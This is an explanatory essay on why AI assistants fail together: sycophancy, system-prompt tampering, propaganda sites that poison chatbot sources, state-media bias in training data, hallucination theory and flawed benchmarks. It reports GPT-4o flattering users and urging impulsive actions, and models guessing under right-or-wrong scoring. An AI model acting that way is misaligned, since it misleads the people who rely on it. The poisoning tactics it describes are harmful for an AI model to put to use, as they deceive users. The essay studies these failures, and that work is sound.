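In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update affected only one company's product, ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

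The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

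The checks before launch missed the fault for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but asking whether people like a model is a poor way to detect that it has learned to please them. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its test results looked good. It has since called that the wrong decision and said it would test for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a launch.

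The museum's old opening hours spread one false belief, whereas a flattering assistant confirms what each person already thinks. Two people with opposite mistakes can therefore both become more certain they are right. Users could recognise the flattery because it appeared in conversations on every subject. A change that affected only one subject, such as which side of a dispute the model presents first, might have lasted much longer.

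### Who can edit the instructions

A company can change an assistant's system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation, without retraining the model. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The replies stopped within about a day, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts.

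*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites xAI's acknowledgement of such a change as an example of direct control over a model. It also cites Google's decision to stop Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. In each case, the fault affected one company's assistant, and outsiders drew attention to it.

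The May change to Grok was easy to notice because its answers included a subject nobody had asked about. The February change was harder to notice because every sentence in an answer can be true even when certain sources are left out. Users found it because Grok displayed the instruction when questioned. Publishing system prompts makes such changes easier to find but doesn't reveal what a company has trained into the weights.

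xAI described both changes as things an employee should not have done. If an owner orders a change, however, it breaks no internal rule and nobody inside the company has to reverse it. The best protection is then probably an assistant from a company that the owner doesn't control.

### A false story and a late correction

Outsiders can influence an assistant without any access to it. In October 2026, an X account posted a video in which a man posing as a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, falsely accused him of sexual abuse. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) reports that the real former pupil said Talarico had never abused him, and that the account posted the video on a Tuesday. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), which called the video fake, is dated Wednesday 21 October, so the correction probably appeared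 within about a day.

AP's *Russia-Linked AI Videos Target Midterms Candidates, Spread Disinformation* reports that X removed the first posts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, told AP that the video was probably the work of Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation network, because the accounts that spread it had shared the network's earlier material.

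NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked AI products about the allegation. Google's AI Overview and Gemini, and Microsoft's Copilot, all repeated it, according to the AFP report in Arab News. Two of the three are Google products, so the three failures aren't independent. When AFP ran its own test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited those fact-checkers.

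Google said its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard first asked. AFP doesn't give the time of either test, so the false answers may have lasted hours or days. Microsoft's explanation is weaker if NewsGuard asked after 21 October, because a correction already existed by then and Copilot didn't use it.

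In either case, the correction depended on journalists who had found the real former pupil. Fact-checkers might never look into a similar lie about a candidate for county office, and the assistants would then have no correction to find.

Errors can spread this way even when no one intends to deceive. Bansal (2025) reports in *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?* that after the shooting of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok generated the false claim that he was "fine and active" and AI Overviews misidentified someone as a potential suspect. Google pays people to check Overviews on routine queries, but one of them told Bansal that they sometimes meet for days to align their judgements, which is far too slow for a breaking story.

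### Pages written for machines

Some propagandists now write mainly for software. According to an article in Lawfare, the Moscow-based Pravda network consists of about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week to dominate search results and influence AI models. It exploits data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. Lawfare gives the example of a Danish fighter pilot who Russian state media claimed had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. The pilot never existed, so reliable outlets had no reason to write about him before the story appeared.

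A shared blind spot can let someone control what many users are told. If all the assistants know nothing about a subject and then find the same false page on it, they repeat the same error, and users can no longer detect it by comparing answers.

NewsGuard's tests suggest that this sometimes works. In March 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time, Lawfare reports. In late April 2026, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of tests, according to Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot* (2026). These tests covered different products and perhaps different kinds of question, so they don't establish a trend. NewsGuard also has an interest in finding such failures, because it offers AI companies data for filtering out false claims.

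The most reassuring evidence comes from an experiment for NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026). NewsGuard helped write 30 questions in English based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Journalists put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), and analysed the answers themselves. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

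The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. The comparison favored ordinary search, because NPR counted a results page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. A reader could still have clicked a false link on a page that passed.

Planted sources can also be domestic, and they don't have to contain falsehoods. For NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), a reporter asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT said that the Democrat had the most detailed published plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about that candidate. The security firm VisionHeight identified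 it as part of a group of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them. Even if everything the Beacon published is true, a voter who reads ChatGPT's answer doesn't learn that its source is political advertising.

How far a bad source spreads depends partly on how many outlets AI assistants cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations of news sites with those sites' traffic. Citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic, depending on the AI system. At the top of that range, the effective number of outlets (the number of equally sized outlets that would give the same concentration) is less than half as large for citations as for traffic. This could make it harder for an unknown site to get cited if the favoured outlets are reliable, but a mistake by one of them would reach more people.

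### Silence that stops at a border

A state can impose the same omission on every model it regulates. Waight and colleagues recall that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's answers closely matched the Chinese government's political preferences. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot typically declined to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Someone who asked another assistant under the same rules could easily have been refused again, while most Western assistants would have described the killings.

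Failures like this are shared within a group of models and absent outside it, so an average error correlation across all models would hide them. They can also last indefinitely, because the authority that could order a fix wants the models to stay silent. A second opinion from outside the group is very effective against them, if the reader can get one.

But choosing a foreign company isn't always enough, because foreign models' training text also includes state media. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

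Researchers trained a version of Llama 2 further on scripted Chinese news to see how such text affects a model. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English.

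In a comparison of 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models gave more favorable answers about governments with more control over their media. Waight and colleagues accept that each of these findings could have an explanation other than state influence, but argue that state influence best explains them all. If so, a Chinese speaker who wants a second opinion may need to ask in another language as well as use another company's model.

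State media's slant is hardest to overcome for speakers of languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Searching the web may not correct it either, since Carragher finds that AI systems favour state-controlled outlets when people ask in the country's own language.

Developers can filter their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites linked to Russian state propaganda and filtered Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter matters because propaganda is often copied to other sites. In Waight and colleagues' Chinese data, only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a list of banned addresses would have missed most of them. However, filtering by topic may also remove what independent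 Russian writers have said about the same subjects, which could leave the model with missing information instead of false information.

### One repair for everyone

OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its faulty update from a service with 500 million weekly users. No publisher could replace a page in that many printed encyclopedias. Officials worry that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, but it also lets developers fix an error in one place.

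Suppose one in every 100,000 people who get a particular wrong answer complains, and a company acts after 50 complaints. By then, a company of any size will have given the wrong answer 5 million times. A company that gives it a million times a day takes five days to act. If ten smaller companies divide the same public equally and all have the same fault, each takes 50 days, and together they give 50 million wrong answers.

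But if only one of the ten has the fault, its users can see rivals giving the correct answer. If that makes them ten times as likely to complain, the company acts after 500,000 wrong answers instead of 5 million. Central repair therefore works best on faults that people can recognise unaided, such as flattery. When people need to see a different answer to notice a fault, relying on one company removes the comparison that would have prompted them to complain.

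How easily a company can fix a fault also depends on where the fault is. A company can delete a line from a system prompt in minutes, but restoring an earlier model helps only if that model doesn't have the same fault, and every version may have learned the same false claim. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training text without damaging the model.

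Companies can also patch individual answers. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its responses had changed. These changes help everyone who asks those questions, but journalists had to find the failures first, and questions nobody tested may still get bad answers.

NewsGuard offers a more systematic repair, a data filter that compares questions and answers with a list of known false claims and gives the model a correction when it finds a match. In NewsGuard's own test, the ten leading chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods 20% of the time, and a system with its safeguards never did. The company supplied both the test and the list, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter handles false claims that the company hasn't yet recorded. If several developers bought the same list, each new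 correction or mistake in it could reach all their users at once.

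## What is proved and what is unknown about the limits of language models

Developers can fix some failures of language models, for example by withdrawing a bad update or filtering out false claims that someone has already recorded. Some researchers argue that other failures cannot be fixed because they follow from what a language model is. If these researchers are right, and the same limit makes every model fail on the same questions, then some shared blind spots are permanent.

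A foundational constraint is a limit that results from how developers build, train or score a system and that more of the same work would not remove. An outdated fact, such as the museum's old opening hours, doesn't qualify because newer web pages would correct it. Researchers have proved a few constraints mathematically, under stated assumptions. They have measured many more weaknesses in existing models, but any of these might be absent from the next model. Other supposed limits are conjectures about the nature of models that no experiment has settled.

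### Why good prediction produces false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a limit for calibrated models on arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from a general rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the facts it would state with a given probability turn up in real text about that often.

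Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays have not yet come up. A calibrated model has to match this rate, so about 20% of the birthdays it states are for people whose birthdays are not in its training text. But nothing in that text indicates which dates are right for these people, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

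In its simplest form, which holds with 99% probability, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. For lunches, the possible falsehoods far outnumber the facts, so the third term is close to zero. But for birthdays the term is 300/364, or 82%, which pushes the bound below zero, so this version proves nothing about them.

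Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a stronger bound, which also allows for questions and for replies of "I don't know". They relate writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, which a model must sort. They prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (true statements / false statements) − miscalibration

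A model can be used as a sorter that accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. Each falsehood the sorter accepts has a probability above 1/F, so the model's chance of writing one of them is at least the share of all falsehoods that the sorter accepts. The sorter will also reject some truths. If the model is calibrated, it gives rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. There are too few true statements to take up much of that probability, so most of it falls on falsehoods. Adding the probability on accepted falsehoods to the probability on rejected ones gives the bound.

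With a large training set, a perfectly calibrated model's minimum error rate on birthdays is close to the share of training examples that are the only one about a particular person. If that share is 20%, the minimum is 19% with a billion examples, but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum from the same assumptions.

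### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to base models, before any tuning. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Tuning moves assistants some way towards such a system. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterwards.

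The bound also depends on facts being arbitrary, meaning that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. Many real facts come with clues, as when a surname suggests a nationality, and these would help a model. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors, and they expect errors in the text to increase hallucination.

Kalai and Vempala's version needs a "regularity" assumption, roughly that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this assumption, their minimum hallucination rate becomes meaningless once the training text is large enough. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the predicted link between hallucination and facts that appear once in the training text.

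Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for base models to err on arithmetic, or on facts that appear several times in the training data. They count the titles of published articles among these repeated facts, because authors and institutions list them in many places. Courts have punished lawyers for filing citations that models invented, and those errors may therefore have some other cause, such as a model too small to store every title.

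Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A developer who removes every false statement may also remove true ones that no other commonly used source supplies.

### How scoring rewards a guess

Even if tuned models need not hallucinate, they still do. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

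"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a mistake | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | When 80% sure |
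|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always answer. If the penalty is 3 (which the 2025 paper misprints as 2), it should answer when it is 80% sure but not when it is 60% sure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. They tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if it judges the two replies inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer interested only in accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the remedy improved every model's score. Without the remedy, all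 four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher.

This is good evidence that leading models answer too readily even when instructed not to. It is weaker evidence that exams caused this, because Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions, not the training. To test the cause, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one rewarded for accuracy and the other penalised for mistakes.

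Asking a model the same question twice has the same weakness as asking two assistants. Differing answers can expose a guess, but a model that has learned a popular misconception will probably repeat it.

Penalties for errors could make some blind spots harder to see. In a long answer, a model can avoid a penalty by leaving out doubtful details, which Kalai and colleagues consider a proper way to handle uncertainty. If every developer adopted such penalties, models with the same gaps in knowledge might leave out some of the same details.

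### A proof that covers every model

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) contains a proof that covers tuned models as well as base models. It uses diagonalisation, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. If we list all the models and all possible questions, we can define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The table shows this for three models.

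| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | No | **Yes** | No |
| Model C | No | No | **Yes** |
| Answer defined as correct | No | No | No |

Each of the three models gets one question wrong, but the other two get that question right, so a majority vote gets every question right. If all three models had answered "yes" to everything, the same method would have made them all wrong on every question. The proof works in both cases, so it can't establish whether models make the same mistakes.

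In the proof, an answer counts as correct only because a particular model didn't give it, so the proof also has no bearing on whether models err about museums, medicine or voting. The same reasoning applies to any list of question-answering computer programs, including those that contain no language model. A computer can work out the answers defined as correct, so some program outside the list gets them all right.

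Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model errs on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. They match question k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder from dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model again has only one question designed to defeat it. Matching the questions with model 1, then models 1 and 2, then models 1, 2 and 3, and so on would repair the proof. Even then, the errors could be rare, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a million but they make up only one in a million whole numbers.

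Another of their theorems concerns a real problem, which is predicting whether a computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. If a model got only a finite number of these questions wrong, someone could add a list of corrections and have a program that Turing proved impossible. Any model that always answers "stops" or "runs forever" must therefore be wrong infinitely often. The theorem doesn't cover models that can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

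Even this theorem doesn't imply that models fail on the same programs. If one model always answers "stops" and another always answers "runs forever", each is wrong about infinitely many programs, but they are never wrong about the same one.

### When models err alike

Whether models fail together depends on how much their training texts overlap, which these proofs leave out. If developers all collect the same web pages, the same facts will be rare in each model's training data, and the models will tend to lack those facts.

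Different language models will not necessarily give the same wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT gave a term from statistics, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme, all of them wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. A single model's guesses can vary too, as in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, where one chatbot gives three different wrong titles for the dissertation. These examples are hand-picked, but they fit the theory, which treats the missing answer as random. Two models that each chose a day of the year at random would agree once in 365 times.

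In practice, models do not always guess at random. Over three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and other models might favour 1 January too. If half of every model's guesses fell on that date, two models would match at least a quarter of the time.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes how a model can often predict text better by giving a common answer than the true one when a fact is rare, for example by predicting that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. *RPDR* (2026) adds that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. This could help explain why different models invented the same names for Rust modules.

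Popular misconceptions lead to shared errors more directly, because the false answer is common in the training text. The bounds on hallucination don't cover this case, since they assume that the text is free of errors. Kalai and colleagues mention it only briefly, as "garbage in, garbage out", and note that tuning has made models less likely to repeat some misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

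| What the common training text contains | Likely failure | Whether comparing models exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact once or not at all, and no tempting alternative | Shared gap | Usually, because guesses differ |
| Little about the fact but much about a similar one | Shared error | Often not |
| Many repetitions of a false claim | Shared error | Only if tuning has corrected some of the models |
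| Two accounts, one much more common | Shared omission | Not if every model gives the common account |

A second assistant can thus reveal most of the failures that Kalai and Vempala proved unavoidable for base models. Shared errors and omissions are more dangerous, but no comparable theorem shows that they are unavoidable, so developers may be able to remove them.

### How often a fact has to appear

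The theory covers facts that appear once or never in the training data. How well models handle facts that appear a few times has to be measured. Badhe and colleagues report that accuracy drops as facts become rarer, and that learning a rare fact can take disproportionately more data.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models without web search on 1,094 questions that sources answer differently. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The questions came from web pages that developers' quality filters tend to discard. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources also supported both accounts, so each account appears in more than one place.

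| Model | Gave both accounts | Gave one | Gave neither, or added a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models rarely failed completely, and within the Qwen3.5 family failures fell steeply as the models grew. These results don't contradict the bound, because the facts tested are rare but not unique. But they suggest that larger models can overcome much of the weakness on rare facts, which would make that weakness a measured limit rather than a foundational one.

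Giving both accounts proved much harder. Developers seldom disclose their training text, so Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in a public web collection supported each account. When the more common account had one standard deviation more support, the rate of complete failures was 10 percentage points lower, but the rate of one-sided answers was 14 points higher. The same increase in support for the less common account went with a 15-point rise in the share of answers giving both. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that models learn the dominant version of a story first.

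On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts. Pan and colleagues regard this as a limitation common to all the models, but they counted only whether a single model gave both, so the models may not always have omitted the same account. If one model gave 26 August and another gave 27 August, a reader who compared them would see the disagreement. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that an account may reflect a mistake in its source, in which case omitting it does the reader no harm.

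### Weaknesses that later models overcame

A weakness can look permanent when it comes from a model's design. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The likely cause is that models read text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters. More training on ordinary text wouldn't change how they split it.

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, reliably gets letter-counting questions right. It spells the word letter by letter and counts as it goes. This lets it work around its inability to read individual letters, so developers didn't have to wait for a model that can.

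ARC-AGI-2, a more striking example, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, the top score was above 90%.

Later scores show that language models can solve puzzles that test whether they can learn a new rule from a few examples, although in May 2025 someone could reasonably have concluded that they were unable to learn one. The scores don't prove that models can now learn any rule, since developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. A low score alone was never evidence of a fundamental limit. Showing such a limit would have required a reason why more training, or more time on each puzzle, could not help.

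If every current model fails on a question, this shared blind spot may come from a limit common to all of them, or it may remain because no developer has tried to fix it.

### Whether models can form beliefs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model forms no beliefs about the world and has nothing inside it that separates a true continuation from a false one. They describe a model's reply as a random walk through a network of words, in which patterns in human text set the chance of each step. In their view, larger models only become better at estimating what people would write. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which people get a plausible answer and feel that they know something, though no one has judged whether the answer is true.

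One comparison of people and models covers seven stages of judgement, from perception to values. At the first stage, for example, a person hears the tone in which someone says "say that again and see what happens", while a model that reads a transcript may miss the threat. The two do receive different information, but a person who read the same transcript wouldn't hear the tone either, and would still have beliefs.

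A language model can accurately be described as a random walk, but this description doesn't establish how the model chooses each word. Kalai and Vempala point out that any way of assigning probabilities to whole documents can also be expressed as probabilities for each next word. Kalai and colleagues add that people, too, produce one word at a time. Many different processes can choose words in sequence, so an argument that language models are limited needs separate evidence about what their process lacks.

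Some evidence suggests that models have an internal sign of truth. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations by examining a model's internal workings, by using the probabilities it gave to words, or by asking it further questions. GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning also suggests that its probabilities carried information about which answers were correct.

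A defender of the Epistemia argument could reply that these signals track familiarity rather than truth. True statements usually appear more often in text than invented ones, so a measure of familiarity would separate a real birthday from a made-up one, but it would also mark a popular misconception as true. Researchers could test this by comparing the signals for common falsehoods with those for obscure truths. If the signals fail on common falsehoods, they would help find gaps in a model's knowledge but miss the errors that models are most likely to share.

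Even an internal signal that tracked truth perfectly might not settle whether a language model has beliefs, because people disagree about what a belief is. Some would count an internal state as a belief if it tracks the facts and guides what the model writes, while others would also require experience of the world.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) use Martin Heidegger's philosophy to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a transformer must always continue the text and so cannot decline to answer. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and some models often produce it. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini on short factual questions because it declined to answer many of them.

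Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a request to explain how Galileo influenced Aristotle, who lived about 1,900 years before him. A model may invent an explanation even though it can give both men's dates when asked. They concede that current leading models are less likely to do this, but say that added safeguards only mask the underlying flaw. If every improvement counts as masking, no result could refute the claim. They propose new tests, which would be more informative if Ackermann and Emanuilov specified in advance what score would prove them wrong.

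Whether models have beliefs matters less to shared blind spots than it may seem. Having beliefs doesn't prevent people from sharing a misconception, and a model could give every voter the right deadline without having beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' worry doesn't depend on how often models err, so it can't be used to predict which errors models share. The most useful part of their argument concerns readers who stop judging answers for themselves. Experiments that give people wrong advice, such as the one about film details that Quattrociocchi and Capraro helped run, directly test whether this happens.

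### What nobody can predict yet

For now, people can discover where models fail together only by asking them questions and comparing the answers. No existing theory can predict:

- **Which questions a new model will fail.** The bound on hallucination gives a minimum error rate for a whole class of facts. Even to calculate that, researchers would need to count facts in the training text, which developers seldom publish.
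- **Whether two models that lack a fact will make the same guess.** This depends on which wrong answers seem likely to each model, and the theory assumes that none stands out.
- **Which misconceptions will survive tuning.** Raters may hold some of them too.
- **What models will leave out.** The proofs that weigh errors against breadth establish that some true statements can go missing, but they don't identify them.
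- **What web search will change.** That depends on which pages the assistants find. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.
- **Which weaknesses the next generation will lose.** Nobody had a theory in May 2025 that could tell whether ARC-AGI-2 would take one year or twenty.

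## What a map of shared blind spots would need

A map of shared blind spots would record which questions several models have got wrong, so that a librarian or a doctor could look up a subject and see whether a second assistant is likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

### What the map would record

For each kind of question, the map needs to show how often each model family fails, how often the failures coincide, and how many people ask. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask about the deadline for objecting to a building application, and two assistants are each wrong 20% of the time. If each person asks one assistant, 2,000 people get a wrong answer. If both assistants give the same wrong answer 5% of the time, 500 of those 2,000 would get the same wrong answer when they checked with the other assistant. On another subject, the assistants might be wrong twice as often but never in the same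 way, which would be worse for people who ask only one assistant but better for those who compare both.

The map would start from a table of test results, called a response matrix by Stanford AIMS Lab, which studies how to measure AI systems. The table has a row for each system, a column for each question, and a blank wherever nobody ran the test. Often each filled cell holds only a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. These scores are enough to calculate how often two models fail together, but not to tell whether they made the same error or both lacked the information, so the map would have to keep the answers themselves.

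Badhe and colleagues sort questions about rare knowledge by language (including dialect), culture and place, specialist field, and time. The time category covers events since a model's training and older history that few web pages discuss. The categories overlap. For example, a small town's new planning rule is local, specialist and recent. A map of shared blind spots would also need to cover ordinary subjects, because categories of rare knowledge miss popular misconceptions.

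Part of such a map already exists. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) used a language model to sort the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets by cause. Researchers can use the results to compare two models' typical weaknesses. However, two models can make the same kind of mistake on different questions, in which case each would catch the other's mistakes.

### Questions that people really ask

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they picked many of their topics by hand, sometimes as outsiders to the country concerned. They suggest finding out what people typically ask language models and sampling at random from those questions.

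The companies hold those questions in their logs, along with the names, illnesses and debts that people mention when they ask. A company could sort conversations by subject on its own computers and publish only the number of people who asked about each, leaving out any subject with fewer than, say, 1,000. Researchers would then write new questions on each subject without seeing anyone's words. But the cut-off would remove the rare subjects on which models have the least information. Merging small subjects would help. For example, the company could report "planning rules in small towns" even if no single town reaches 1,000.

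A purely random sample would also miss many rare subjects. If one question in 1,000 is about planning rules, a sample of 500 questions has a 61% chance of containing none. Researchers would do better to take a fixed number of questions on each subject and weight the results by the published counts.

Even perfect logs contain only the questions people thought to ask. The traveller in the earlier example never asked about the six-month passport rule because she didn't know it existed. Some questions therefore have to come from people who know the subject, such as border staff.

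### When every model disagrees with the answer key

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* publishes question-by-question results from the HELM exam data that Kim and colleagues studied. The first sample question asks how a court would probably rule on a law that makes new candidates collect five times as many signatures as established ones. None of the 71 models chose the official answer, D. The page shows six of their answers, and five are B. Either the models share an error about constitutional law or the answer key is wrong. Testing more models would not settle which, so someone has to ask a lawyer.

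Wrong answer keys are common even in carefully made tests. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The later figure may include less serious errors.

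SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, had similar problems. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) to replace an older benchmark that had become unreliable. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some hidden tests checked for details that weren't in the instructions, so a model could write working code and still fail. If every model failed such a task, a map based on the scores would show a shared blind spot that didn't exist. Other tests were too lenient, which could keep a real blind spot off the map.

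The size of the problem depends on the definition of "broken". OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 27.4% of tasks as broken, while its human engineers, five to a task, counted 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent check of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Much of the difference may come from lenient tests, which make a task too easy instead of unsolvable. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and without those tasks their total falls to about 25%.

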